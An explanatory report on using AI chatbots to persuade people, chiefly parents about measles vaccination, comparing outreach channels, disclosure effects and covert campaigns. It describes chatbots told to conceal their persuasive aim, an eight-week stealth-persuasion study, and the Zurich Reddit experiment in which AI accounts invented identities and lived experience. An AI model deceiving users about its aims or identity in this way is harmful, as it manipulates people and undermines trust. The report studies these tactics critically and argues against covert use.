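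In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but is less certain. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships and holding an audience's attention, and rates current AI between an average person and an average professional. The experiments suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world. This argument is weakened by the fact that an AI that persuaded people in private conversations would leave few visible traces.

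The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* gives a more general reason to worry about reach first. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Results from earlier sections fit this pattern. Combining everything that made chatbots more persuasive in the large British study would make them only about 1.7 times as persuasive as the average version. In contrast, about 80% of parents used the chatbot when Chinese teachers invited them, 47 times the 1.7% who answered the American campaign. A ministry with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on getting teachers and nurses to help than on making its chatbot more persuasive.

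Others expect the effects to become large. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Chen and colleagues thought in 2025 that chatbots were not much more of a threat than ordinary campaigning, but that this would probably change as more people used them. An assistant that people consult every day already has their attention, which an operator texting strangers has to compete for.

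People have begun to ask AI assistants about elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Anthropic's Claude how to help stop a mayoral candidate she opposed, and Claude recommended voting for the incumbent. About half of American adults have used a chatbot and a quarter use one daily, according to a June Pew Research Center survey reported by CyberScoop. One in five British adults had used an AI chatbot or AI search to find information about elections, according to the newsletter Anchor Change.

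Suppose a company made its assistant slightly favor one side of an issue, and this moved each daily user by one point. If daily users made up a quarter of the population, the average shift would be 0.25 points. That is more than the text campaign achieves, even though each of its conversations moves people by over 12 points. Repeated use might also keep the effect from fading.

But not every daily user asks about politics or vaccines. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters in which only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 68% expected to use news articles. An assistant that only answers questions may also do little to change opinions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable effect when a model discussed a topic normally, and a large one when the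 researchers told it to argue a side. But Hewitt and colleagues found that models moved opinions even without such instructions, so the question is still open.

The sceptics seem right about campaigns that have to seek people out, and the midterm figures support them. Their argument is much weaker for assistants that people already consult, but a ministry has no power to steer users through these assistants, so the companies that run them would have to do it.

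### Comparing the channels

A ministry could invite people to talk in several ways. The costs below are for recruiting someone, before paying for the AI.

| Channel | Uptake | Cost of recruiting one person | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | About 1% to 2% reply | About $1.80, if a text costs 3 cents | People whose numbers the operator has |
| Advertisements leading to a chatbot | 0.9% wrote two or more messages, for a $1 reward | About $2.60 to $3.60 | Users of the platform who are curious or want the reward |
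| Clinics | No comparable figure | About $1.50, if a nurse on $45 an hour spends two minutes | Families with an appointment |
| Schools | About 80% in the Chinese trial | A little of a teacher's time | Parents of enrolled children |
| Replies on social media | Readers don't have to opt in | Almost nothing | People in the discussion and anyone reading it |
| General assistants | A quarter of US adults use one daily | Nothing, but the operator has no control | People who think to ask |

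Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot in two small campaigns on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 on advertisements that offered no reward, and 55 people wrote at least one message to the chatbot. When they offered $1 for a conversation, advertisements and rewards together cost $264.35 and brought in 102 people. Of the 8,253 users who saw the second advertisement, 73 wrote at least twice.

The AI itself cost them about five cents per conversation, in which it typically wrote fewer than 300 words. A careful health chatbot would cost more because it also has to read vetted documents. Suppose it replies six times, reading about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before each reply and writing 2,000 in total. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, which Anthropic charged for the models in that study, reading would cost 9 cents and writing 3 cents. A second model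 to check the claims might double the total to about 25 cents. Prices differ widely between models and change often, but even at five times these prices the conversation would cost about $1.20, less than recruiting someone to take part. So cheaper models will save a campaign very little unless it also finds a cheaper way to reach people.

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising, and Simon cites a similar range as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. But two assumptions behind the comparison favour the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, and used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would survive, though they noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with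 it than paid survey participants did. With the median answer, video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, so the chatbot may be the worse value. Only a field trial could settle it.

Advertising is also easier to scale up. The survey platform the researchers used had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans might produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Most other organisations might get fewer, because a university placed the advertisement and people are more willing to respond to universities.

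Clinics and schools are more promising for vaccination because parents know the person inviting them and have a reason to think about the subject. A nurse could offer the chatbot in the waiting room and answer any questions it couldn't. The high uptake in China may not carry over to countries where parents are less inclined to do what a teacher suggests. The high uptake also raises a question about consent, since parents may feel unable to refuse a request from their child's teacher. The invitation should make clear that nobody at the school will know who took part.

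On social media, an operator can reply to people who are already discussing vaccines. A single well-targeted message can have most of the effect of a full conversation, and Linch cites a covert experiment on Reddit in which AI comments changed minds unusually often. People who read the thread without posting also see the reply. But a labelled reply from a ministry is easy to scroll past, and most threads have few readers, so the operator's reach depends mainly on which discussions the platform shows to people.

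A ministry can influence general assistants openly by publishing good information for them to find. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study which found that assistants often draw on campaign websites and party platforms. The study advised campaigns to write pages that begin with a problem, phrased much as a person would put it to a chatbot. A health ministry could publish a clear, sourced page on each common worry about the measles vaccine. This would cost little and also help people who use ordinary search engines, but it wouldn't guarantee accurate answers. Anchor Change reports that the think tank Demos asked AI services questions about three Scottish constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34% of them.

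### Who gets left out

Every channel misses some people, often the ones the ministry most wants to reach. Text campaigns miss people who filter messages from unknown numbers or whose numbers the ministry doesn't have. Clinics miss families who avoid doctors. Schools miss homeschooled children, as well as babies, who are at the greatest risk from measles. About half of American adults have never used a chatbot, and some of them would find it hard or unpleasant to start.

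Chatbots can also reach people other campaigns miss. They answer late at night and in many languages, and some parents would rather type an embarrassing question than ask a doctor. This helps people who are short of time or shy around officials more than it helps people who distrust the ministry altogether, because those people would first have to accept its invitation to use the chatbot.

This matters a lot for measles, which spreads easily unless about 95% of people are immune. Unvaccinated children are often concentrated in particular schools and communities, so an outbreak can start in one town while the national average looks safe. A campaign that raises vaccination by a point in well-covered places but not in that town will improve the average and barely reduce the risk. The ministry should measure uptake in each area and send nurses, interpreters or trusted local people where few parents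 answer the chatbot.

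## Persuading openly: what disclosure does to the effect

Telling people that they are talking to an AI usually has little effect on how much it persuades them, but telling them what it is trying to persuade them of can halve the effect. A similar disclosure did not clearly make a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories less persuasive. A health ministry that runs an open campaign has to disclose both, so it needs to know how much less persuasive the campaign would be.

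### One chatbot, three disclosures

The best comparison of identity and intent disclosure is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with 1,500 British adults, which supplied the 12.6-point effect in the earlier calculation about reach. In July 2026, each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six exchanges. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They always instructed the model to persuade the user with facts and evidence and not to admit that this was the goal.

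Only the information around the chat varied. About a third of participants saw no disclosure. Another third first saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge and an explanation that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", which a banner repeated during the chat. For everyone else, the card also included the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and pointed out that they told the chatbot to hide its aim.

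| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the AI label made a difference of 0.06 points, and the data rule out an effect of much more than two points in either direction. The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, and the researchers estimate that it weakened persuasion on all 60 issues. Only 79% of the people who saw the disclosure remembered it correctly afterwards, so the reduction among people who took it in was probably closer to 8.6 points.

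These are before-and-after changes, so they may include some movement that persuasion didn't cause. If two points of each change came from ordinary variation or a wish to please the researchers, the disclosure would have cut real persuasion from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60%.

People who knew the aim argued back more. About 15% of them wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7% of the others. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. But they found the conversation more manipulative, even though an automated check rated about 95% of the chatbot's claims as accurate in every group. So the disclosure made people discount information that was mostly true, which may be reasonable when a chatbot argues only one side of a contested policy.

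The intent disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign, which the AI label alone did not. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the disclosure rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable than people who saw only the AI label, and were 0.35 points more inclined to penalise the organisation behind it. These changes are modest, and the average participant still found the approach more acceptable than not.

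### Why the AI label matters so little

The label in this experiment disclosed something people already knew. Of those who saw no label, 98% still said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, and 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Labeling a message's source may not change how persuasive it is, even when readers can't otherwise tell who wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the attribution made no significant difference. However, older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. The data are from 2024, and opinions of AI may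 have changed since.

The same seems to hold for conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. Among the people told they had an "expert", 45% clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, but the result was similar when the researchers left out those who suspected.

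Disclosure may matter more for vaccine sceptics. The study closest to the ministry's problem is by Ballot and colleagues, who recruited 554 British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Compared with a chat about the fire department, belief in the theory fell 7.9 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI, and 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference.

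However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and these people may have been the hardest to persuade. If they had responded like the people whose partner was labeled an AI, the human label's advantage would fall from 5.9 points to about 4.

On lighter subjects, believing that the partner is an AI can even make people easier to persuade. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought another person was writing them. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI won't change its position, so there is little point in arguing with it.

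Perhaps people accept a machine's judgement about exercise but suspect it of bias about vaccines. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and recruited different people. If it is right, labelling a chatbot on the ministry's website would not weaken its effect, since visitors will know what it is anyway. The label could matter more in a text message, which a parent might think a nurse had typed. On Ballot and colleagues' figures, an AI label would then reduce the effect by about two fifths. But the ministry could not honestly keep that part of the effect, since it depends on the parent being wrong about who is writing.

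### Why debunking seemed to survive disclosure

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested the effect of disclosing the AI's intent to persuade people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their "Overt" version added one sentence to the usual introduction, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. Belief fell by 9.1 points among the 132 people who read this sentence and by 10.9 among the 333 who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

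The experiment was too small to show that the announcement left the chatbot's effect intact. The researchers' best estimate is that the chatbot kept 84% of its effect, but the plausible range is 49% to 125%. If the announcement had halved the effect, the experiment would have had about a one in four chance of missing it. The reduction was 5 points smaller than in the policy experiment, with a margin of error of almost 5 points, so the two announcements may have had much more similar effects than these estimates suggest.

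If the difference is real, one likely reason is that a debunking chatbot's aim is obvious. The participant describes a theory and the chatbot replies with reasons to doubt it, so disclosing that aim adds little. A policy chatbot that opens with surprising facts could be mistaken for an information service. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research suggesting that disclosure changes people's responses mainly when it reveals an intent they had not noticed.

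The wording also differed. Costello and colleagues still assured participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a card that told participants the chatbot had instructions to conceal its aim, which is a good reason to distrust the rest of what it says. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to reveal, so it might keep more than half of its effect. But the card disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the loss.

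The campaign may also have affected the result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mentioned it to everyone, so it can't explain the difference between their groups on its own. But people may become warier when they learn that a campaign's chatbot was instructed to change their opinion than when a university tells them the same about a chatbot in an experiment.

The effect of disclosure could also depend on the subject. Someone who learns that a chatbot will argue for a new tax can reasonably expect it to leave out the case against, whereas a chatbot correcting a false belief about the moon landings has no comparable case to leave out. But suspicion about the source can also weaken factual correction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, GPT-4.1 talked to 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves.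 When participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a picture of its maker's founder with a politician from the other side, the conversation corrected their misconceptions 28% less. A milder message without the picture reduced the correction by 23%.

These participants stayed interested, and those who saw the stronger message wrote and argued more. A government chatbot could meet the same resistance from parents who voted for another party, even if it talked only about measles.

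### Warnings about AI in general

A general warning about AI can make people harder to persuade, even if it doesn't tell them how a particular chatbot was instructed. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before a political conversation, some participants read that language models can have motives besides accuracy, may present only one side, and can be prompted to "persuade or manipulate". The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

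In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, with no detectable difference between them. General suspicion may therefore matter more than knowing the exact aim, and a warning can halve persuasion without revealing a hidden instruction. However, both warnings mentioned bias and manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show what a plain statement of the aim would do. Trust in AI overall did not fall significantly.

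Teaching people how language models work can have a similar effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some of their 274 participants act as a language model in training, choosing the next word in a sentence and picking the answers people would prefer. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then used a chatbot that asked for donations to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without giving a reason, or recommended a hotel.

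People who played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the game group would have been. Fewer of the game players gave to the charity, and fewer gave to the chatbot that had no good reason for asking. Among those who gave, the game players gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43, compared with $61). They may have become somewhat better at telling good requests from bad ones, but the groups were too small to be sure.

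A ministry should therefore expect honest persuasion to get harder as schools and journalists teach people to be careful with AI. It would be wrong to oppose this teaching, which also protects parents from people who sell fake cures. Orchinik and Rand suggest looking for warnings that protect people from manipulation without making them reject accurate information, and say the effects on prosocial persuasion still need testing.

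### What an open campaign loses and keeps

If disclosing the intent of the ministry's chatbot halved its effect, the average shift among a million parents who received a text would fall from 0.21 points to 0.11, before any fading. The ministry could make up for this by doubling uptake, perhaps through nurses or teachers, who may be more willing to help if they can tell parents exactly what the chatbot is for.

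Disclosure could also discourage people from starting a conversation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card left before the chat began. But participants were paid to stay, whereas a parent loses nothing by ignoring a text.

An operator promoting a contested policy has little right to complain about the persuasion it loses through disclosure, because that persuasion worked only while people didn't know the aim. The persuasion that remains is more defensible. The people who moved by 6.3 points had seen the chatbot's instructions, which is close to a direct test of whether its persuasion still works when it is done openly.

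The loss of persuasive effect is more troubling for well-established facts. A parent who discounts a true statement about the measles vaccine because a ministry wants them to believe it may end up with a less accurate view of the risks. But hiding the aim would mislead the parent about the purpose of the conversation. The ministry would do better to look for a complete disclosure that doesn't make its chatbot sound more sinister than it is.

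It could start by comparing these wordings, each of which adds to the one before:

| Wording | What the addition would test |
|---|---|
| "This is an AI run by the health ministry." | The starting point for the comparison |
| "It will try to persuade you that the measles vaccine is safe." | The cost of stating the aim plainly |
| "It must use accurate evidence and tell you about the risks. You can read its instructions here." | Whether a credible limit on the chatbot wins back trust |
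| "AI can make mistakes or leave things out, so check anything that matters with your doctor." | The cost of also advising caution |

The third wording would have to be true, so the ministry would need to enforce that limit before advertising it. Parents might find the wording reassuring or take it for a sales pitch.

The ministry should randomly assign each parent a wording and put it in the invitation, so that it can see how many people each version puts off. It should then compare vaccination rates among everyone it invited, including parents who never used the chatbot. Otherwise a wording that drove away the most sceptical parents would look more persuasive only because the remaining ones were easier to convince. Another group should receive the ministry's ordinary reminder, to show whether the chatbot works better than the reminder.

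The trial would need about 800 conversations per wording to reliably detect the loss of a quarter of an 11-point effect on beliefs, if parents' answers varied as much as those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. At an uptake of 1.7%, the ministry would have to text about 47,000 parents per wording, which would cost roughly $1,400 at 3 cents a text. Detecting a difference in vaccinations would probably take many more parents.

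## Persuading covertly: results, exposure and cost

In the best field test so far, eight weeks of covert persuasion changed people's views only about a tenth as much as one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly. Covert campaigns also tend to be exposed, and the damage can then far outweigh any gains. An operator may still be tempted to hide its persuasion if it expects disclosure to halve the effect.

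### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without this modification, and people in one of them then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

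The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the overt conversation. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, these shifts would be about 1 and 11 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The stealth effect may be zero. If the groups were about the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin, but probably not enough to exclude zero.

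A likely reason for the weak result is that people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot. The average rightly includes those who never did, since a real covert campaign wouldn't reach them either. Even when the subject comes up, a covert chatbot can only add a remark while helping with something else. It can't ask for the person's reasons and spend ten minutes answering them, which is how chatbots do most of their persuading.

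An operator could use these figures to ask how many people would have to accept an open conversation before it did more good than a hidden one:

**break-even uptake = covert effect ÷ open effect = 0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 9%**

If 10% of a population had the overt conversation, the average shift across the whole population would be 0.036 standard deviations, slightly more than if everyone had used the stealth chatbot for eight weeks. On the yes-or-no question, about 5% would be enough to match the stealth chatbot, though rounding makes that figure very rough.

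The 9% depends on several assumptions. It takes both effects at face value, although the overt conversation came last and may have had little time to fade. In the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. The calculation also treats Kalla's overt conversation as an open campaign, which would have to state its operator and aim and might lose half its effect by doing so. In the covert campaign's favour, it assumes that everyone uses the doctored chatbot. Changing these assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

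| Assumption | Break-even uptake |
|---|---|
| Both effects as measured | 9% |
| Stating the aim halves the open effect | 19% |
| The open effect fades as it did in the British study | 22% to 26% |
| It halves and then fades | 45% to 52% |
| Both effects as measured, but only a quarter of people use the covert chatbot | 2.4% |

A health ministry would fall short on every row of the table if it invited parents by text message and got the 1.7% reply rate of the American campaign, but it would clear every row if it invited them through schools and got the 80% uptake of the Chinese trial. The ministry, like most operators, has no popular chatbot that it could covertly alter. The covert option in this comparison is therefore available only to the companies that run general assistants and to a government that could pressure them.

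Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into an overtly persuasive conversation. Those experiments would overstate what benevolent campaigns can do for the same reason. However, Kalla's study covered only one economic policy. Parents of a newborn might ask a chatbot about vaccines every week, which would give a hidden persuader many more chances to influence them.

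Hidden persuasion can also work well when someone asks a chatbot for help choosing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this by having people pick a book from a real eBook catalogue, to receive after the experiment. When a chatbot actively promoted sponsored books, 61% of people chose one, substantially more than when the researchers merely placed those books in front of them. Only 18% noticed any persuasion, and this fell to under 10% when the chatbot concealed its intent.

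A person's choice of novel is much easier to influence than their opinion on economic policy. They have little at stake, want a recommendation and decide on the spot. The nearest equivalent for the ministry might be a parent who is willing to vaccinate and asks an assistant which clinic to use. The researchers also tested a version that warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, and that version also clearly beat placement alone. The ministry could help that parent just as openly.

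### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known covert trial of AI persuasion took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts there, which posted more than 1,500 comments.

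*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three versions of the design. The first used standard language models. The second also gave the models the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the person's past posts. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. Each time, the software drafted sixteen replies and another model picked the one to post. The researchers instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

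Many of the accounts used invented identities. According to the forum's moderators, these included a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

In a draft the team circulated, the personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the standard replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. The team put the rate for human commenters at about 3%. If these figures are right, profiling people from their posting histories, one of the things users most resented, raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

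The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the human figure covers everyone who comments, including people who write one hasty sentence, while the AI posted the best of sixteen attempts. Everyone who posts on the forum has asked for counterarguments, so the researchers didn't have to win their attention, which most campaigns fail to do. Some users also asked how the researchers could know that the accounts awarding deltas belonged to people. No group received replies labeled as AI, so the experiment can't show that secrecy made the accounts more persuasive.

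The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The researchers replied that the risk was low and that the public needed to know what malicious actors could already do.

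The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators complained to the university before telling the forum about the experiment. The university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher and would review such studies more strictly, but that this one offered important insights at minimal risk. The researchers had justified the experiment by its value to the public, but after the public reaction they decided not to publish, so it never went through peer review.

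Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model classify all 1,532 of them. About 43% claimed an identity for the writer, and 46% referred to an identity of the reader or of some group. In 65%, the writer appealed to first-hand experience, which no language model could have had. One comment, written as if by someone who works in tech, argued against leaving politics to the educated by citing invented construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

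The accounts also cited outside sources in 75% of comments and disagreed with or corrected the reader in 93%. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human comments make no claim to authority, and that those that do usually rely on experience. Jaidka and Ahmed also flagged reasoning that invites common mistakes, such as using a vivid case to suggest that something happens often, which they found in 44% of comments.

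Two human annotators agreed closely with the model about these reasoning mistakes, but the researchers had already used the same examples to refine their definitions. The analysis describes what the accounts wrote but doesn't connect it to the deltas, so it can't show whether the invented biographies helped persuade anyone. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs give some reason to doubt that they did, since stories without facts worked poorly there.

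Jaidka and Ahmed think research ethics pays too little attention to communities. Consent rules protect each participant, but a forum also depends on its members expecting that someone who describes a trauma has lived through it. They suggest consulting communities first, disclosing AI authorship, and prohibiting invented identities in places where people go to deliberate. They think disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because someone also has to check how a system makes itself seem credible.

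### The Pentagon's campaign in the Philippines

In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had secretly campaigned against China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines, starting in 2020. People, not language models, ran the fake social media accounts it used. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that posed as Filipinos and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, often with a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The military later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin.

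American officials were angry that China had blamed the United States for the virus and feared that China would win influence by supplying vaccines. One senior officer told Reuters that they were looking at "how we could drag China through the mud", not at public health, so this was not prosocial persuasion.

The harm to public health may have been serious, but nobody has measured it. Sinovac's vaccine was the first to reach the Philippines, in early 2021. It was less effective than the best Western vaccines, but a study of about ten million people in Chile found that it prevented 86% of deaths. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and nearly 24,000 people had died of Covid-19. But supplies were short, and many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine. The fake accounts can't explain all of the hesitancy and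 may explain very little of it.

Secrecy made the campaign harder to stop. At least six senior American diplomats responsible for the region objected, according to Reuters, and the military overruled them. Doctors and Filipino officials, who would have objected much more loudly, didn't know about the campaign. Facebook's staff identified fake accounts within months and warned the Pentagon, but the anti-vaccine messages continued until the White House ordered the military to stop them in spring 2021. Even then, the military could not tell Filipinos that the messages were misleading without revealing who had written them. After Reuters published the story, the Pentagon admitted to the Philippine government that it had made "missteps".

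The military's other covert accounts seem to have achieved little. In 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that studies online networks, examined several years of activity by covert pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Facebook had removed. The average tweet received about half a like. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military.

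### Covert AI campaigns since then

Language models have made such campaigns cheaper to run, but there is still no public evidence of one that has moved many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of the operations it had caught. OpenAI rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a policy response or a call to violence. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations scored above 2. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

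Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale and investigates such operations for OpenAI, explained in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation, but an operation still has to reach people in a way that seems credible. Honest campaigns have the same problem with uptake, but they can ask a school or a clinic for help.

Covert operations continued in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers four of them, including one that the company calls China's "cyber special operations". In August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Leaked documents described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) suggest that GoLaxy, a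 Chinese company, used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

The same methods can serve companies' interests. Tadepalli writes that a watchdog called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against American export controls and for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that an unknown account posting a stock phrase has ever changed anyone's mind about this.

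These failures support only limited conclusions, because OpenAI can only see what people do with its own products and has a commercial interest in reporting that those products do little harm. An operation that used another company's model, or one that anybody can download, might not appear in its reports. The clumsiest operations are also the easiest to catch. But Kalla's stealth chatbot had its users' attention for eight weeks and still changed very little, so the low reach of the known operations probably isn't just a result of more effective ones going undetected.

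A newer route, through AI assistants' answers, may matter more. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, warns that language models' answers occasionally link to websites and posts belonging to foreign information operations. An operation linked in this way wouldn't need followers, because the assistant would bring it readers who had asked a question and trusted the reply. It is still unclear how often this happens or whether it changes what people believe.

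### Whether an emergency could justify secrecy

Suppose measles is spreading in a town where many parents distrust the health ministry and delete its messages. Several babies too young for the vaccine are in hospital. The ministry could have a chatbot join a parents' group, pose as a local mother and say only true things about the vaccine. The ministry would then be deceiving parents only about who was speaking.

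A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could defend this. Most people would lie to a stranger to save a child's life, and this lie might save several. Some parents might be glad afterwards that someone had persuaded them. The disguise might also help, since Ballot and colleagues' chatbot was more persuasive to vaccine sceptics who thought it was human. Objecting that the ministry would fail the publicity condition doesn't answer this argument, because the consequentialist denies that the condition should hold when lives are at stake.

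The practical case for covert persuasion is much weaker. An outbreak has to be stopped within weeks, and eight weeks of hidden argument had almost no effect in Kalla's experiment. An emergency also makes openness easier, because worried parents look for information and are more likely to accept an offer to talk. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot was not clearly less persuasive when people knew it would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Parents who refuse to deal with the ministry at all are the hardest to reach openly, but they would also react worst if they discovered the covert persuasion.

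A rough calculation shows how much the net effect of a covert campaign depends on its chance of exposure. If Kalla's one-percentage-point effect carried over from opinions to vaccinations, which is a generous assumption, a campaign that reached 100,000 reluctant parents would gain 1,000 vaccinations. If 600,000 children are born in the country each year, and news of the campaign lowered vaccination by one percentage point for a year, 6,000 vaccinations would be lost. The campaign would then do more harm than good if the chance of exposure were above one in six, or above one in eighteen if trust took three years to recover.

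The loss may be larger than one point. In 2011 the CIA used a sham hepatitis B vaccination drive in Pakistan as cover while it tried to confirm where Osama bin Laden was living. After the story came out that summer, the Taliban used it to discredit vaccination. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared districts before and after, and estimated that vaccination rates fell 12% to 20% more for each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. Children missed vaccines that were unrelated to the CIA's operation. A spy agency's ruse in a country with an armed insurgency is an extreme case, and a chatbot that told the truth about measles would probably cause less anger. Still, the loss was greatest among people who already had reasons for suspicion, and a covert health campaign would target such people.

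The chance of exposure is harder to estimate. AI might lower it, because a chatbot needs fewer employees who could talk to a journalist. But AI companies and platforms now look for covert campaigns on their services, and any parent in a small town might ask who this mother is and which school her children go to. A larger campaign would help more people if it worked, but it would also be more likely to be exposed and would do more damage when it was. Exposure would therefore do the most damage in the emergencies that seem to justify secrecy.

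Mistakes would be harder to fix as well. If the chatbot wrongly reassured the parent of a child who had reacted badly to a first dose, the ministry would need to reach that parent quickly. Costello and colleagues could correct their AI's false claims by telling people that it had misled them, but the ministry would have to admit both that the advice was wrong and that the mother who gave it didn't exist. It would be under pressure to say nothing, as the American military did in the Philippines.

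One covert campaign would also make it easier for other operators to run their own. The Pentagon justified its campaign partly by pointing to China's disinformation, and China can now cite the Pentagon's campaign in the same way. *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers what AI agents could do in offensive information operations and places the United States at the start of a new chapter in propaganda. A health ministry posting as a fictional mother would hardly be the start of such campaigns, but its government would find it awkward to condemn anyone else's. The next minister would also inherit the software, the accounts and a precedent.

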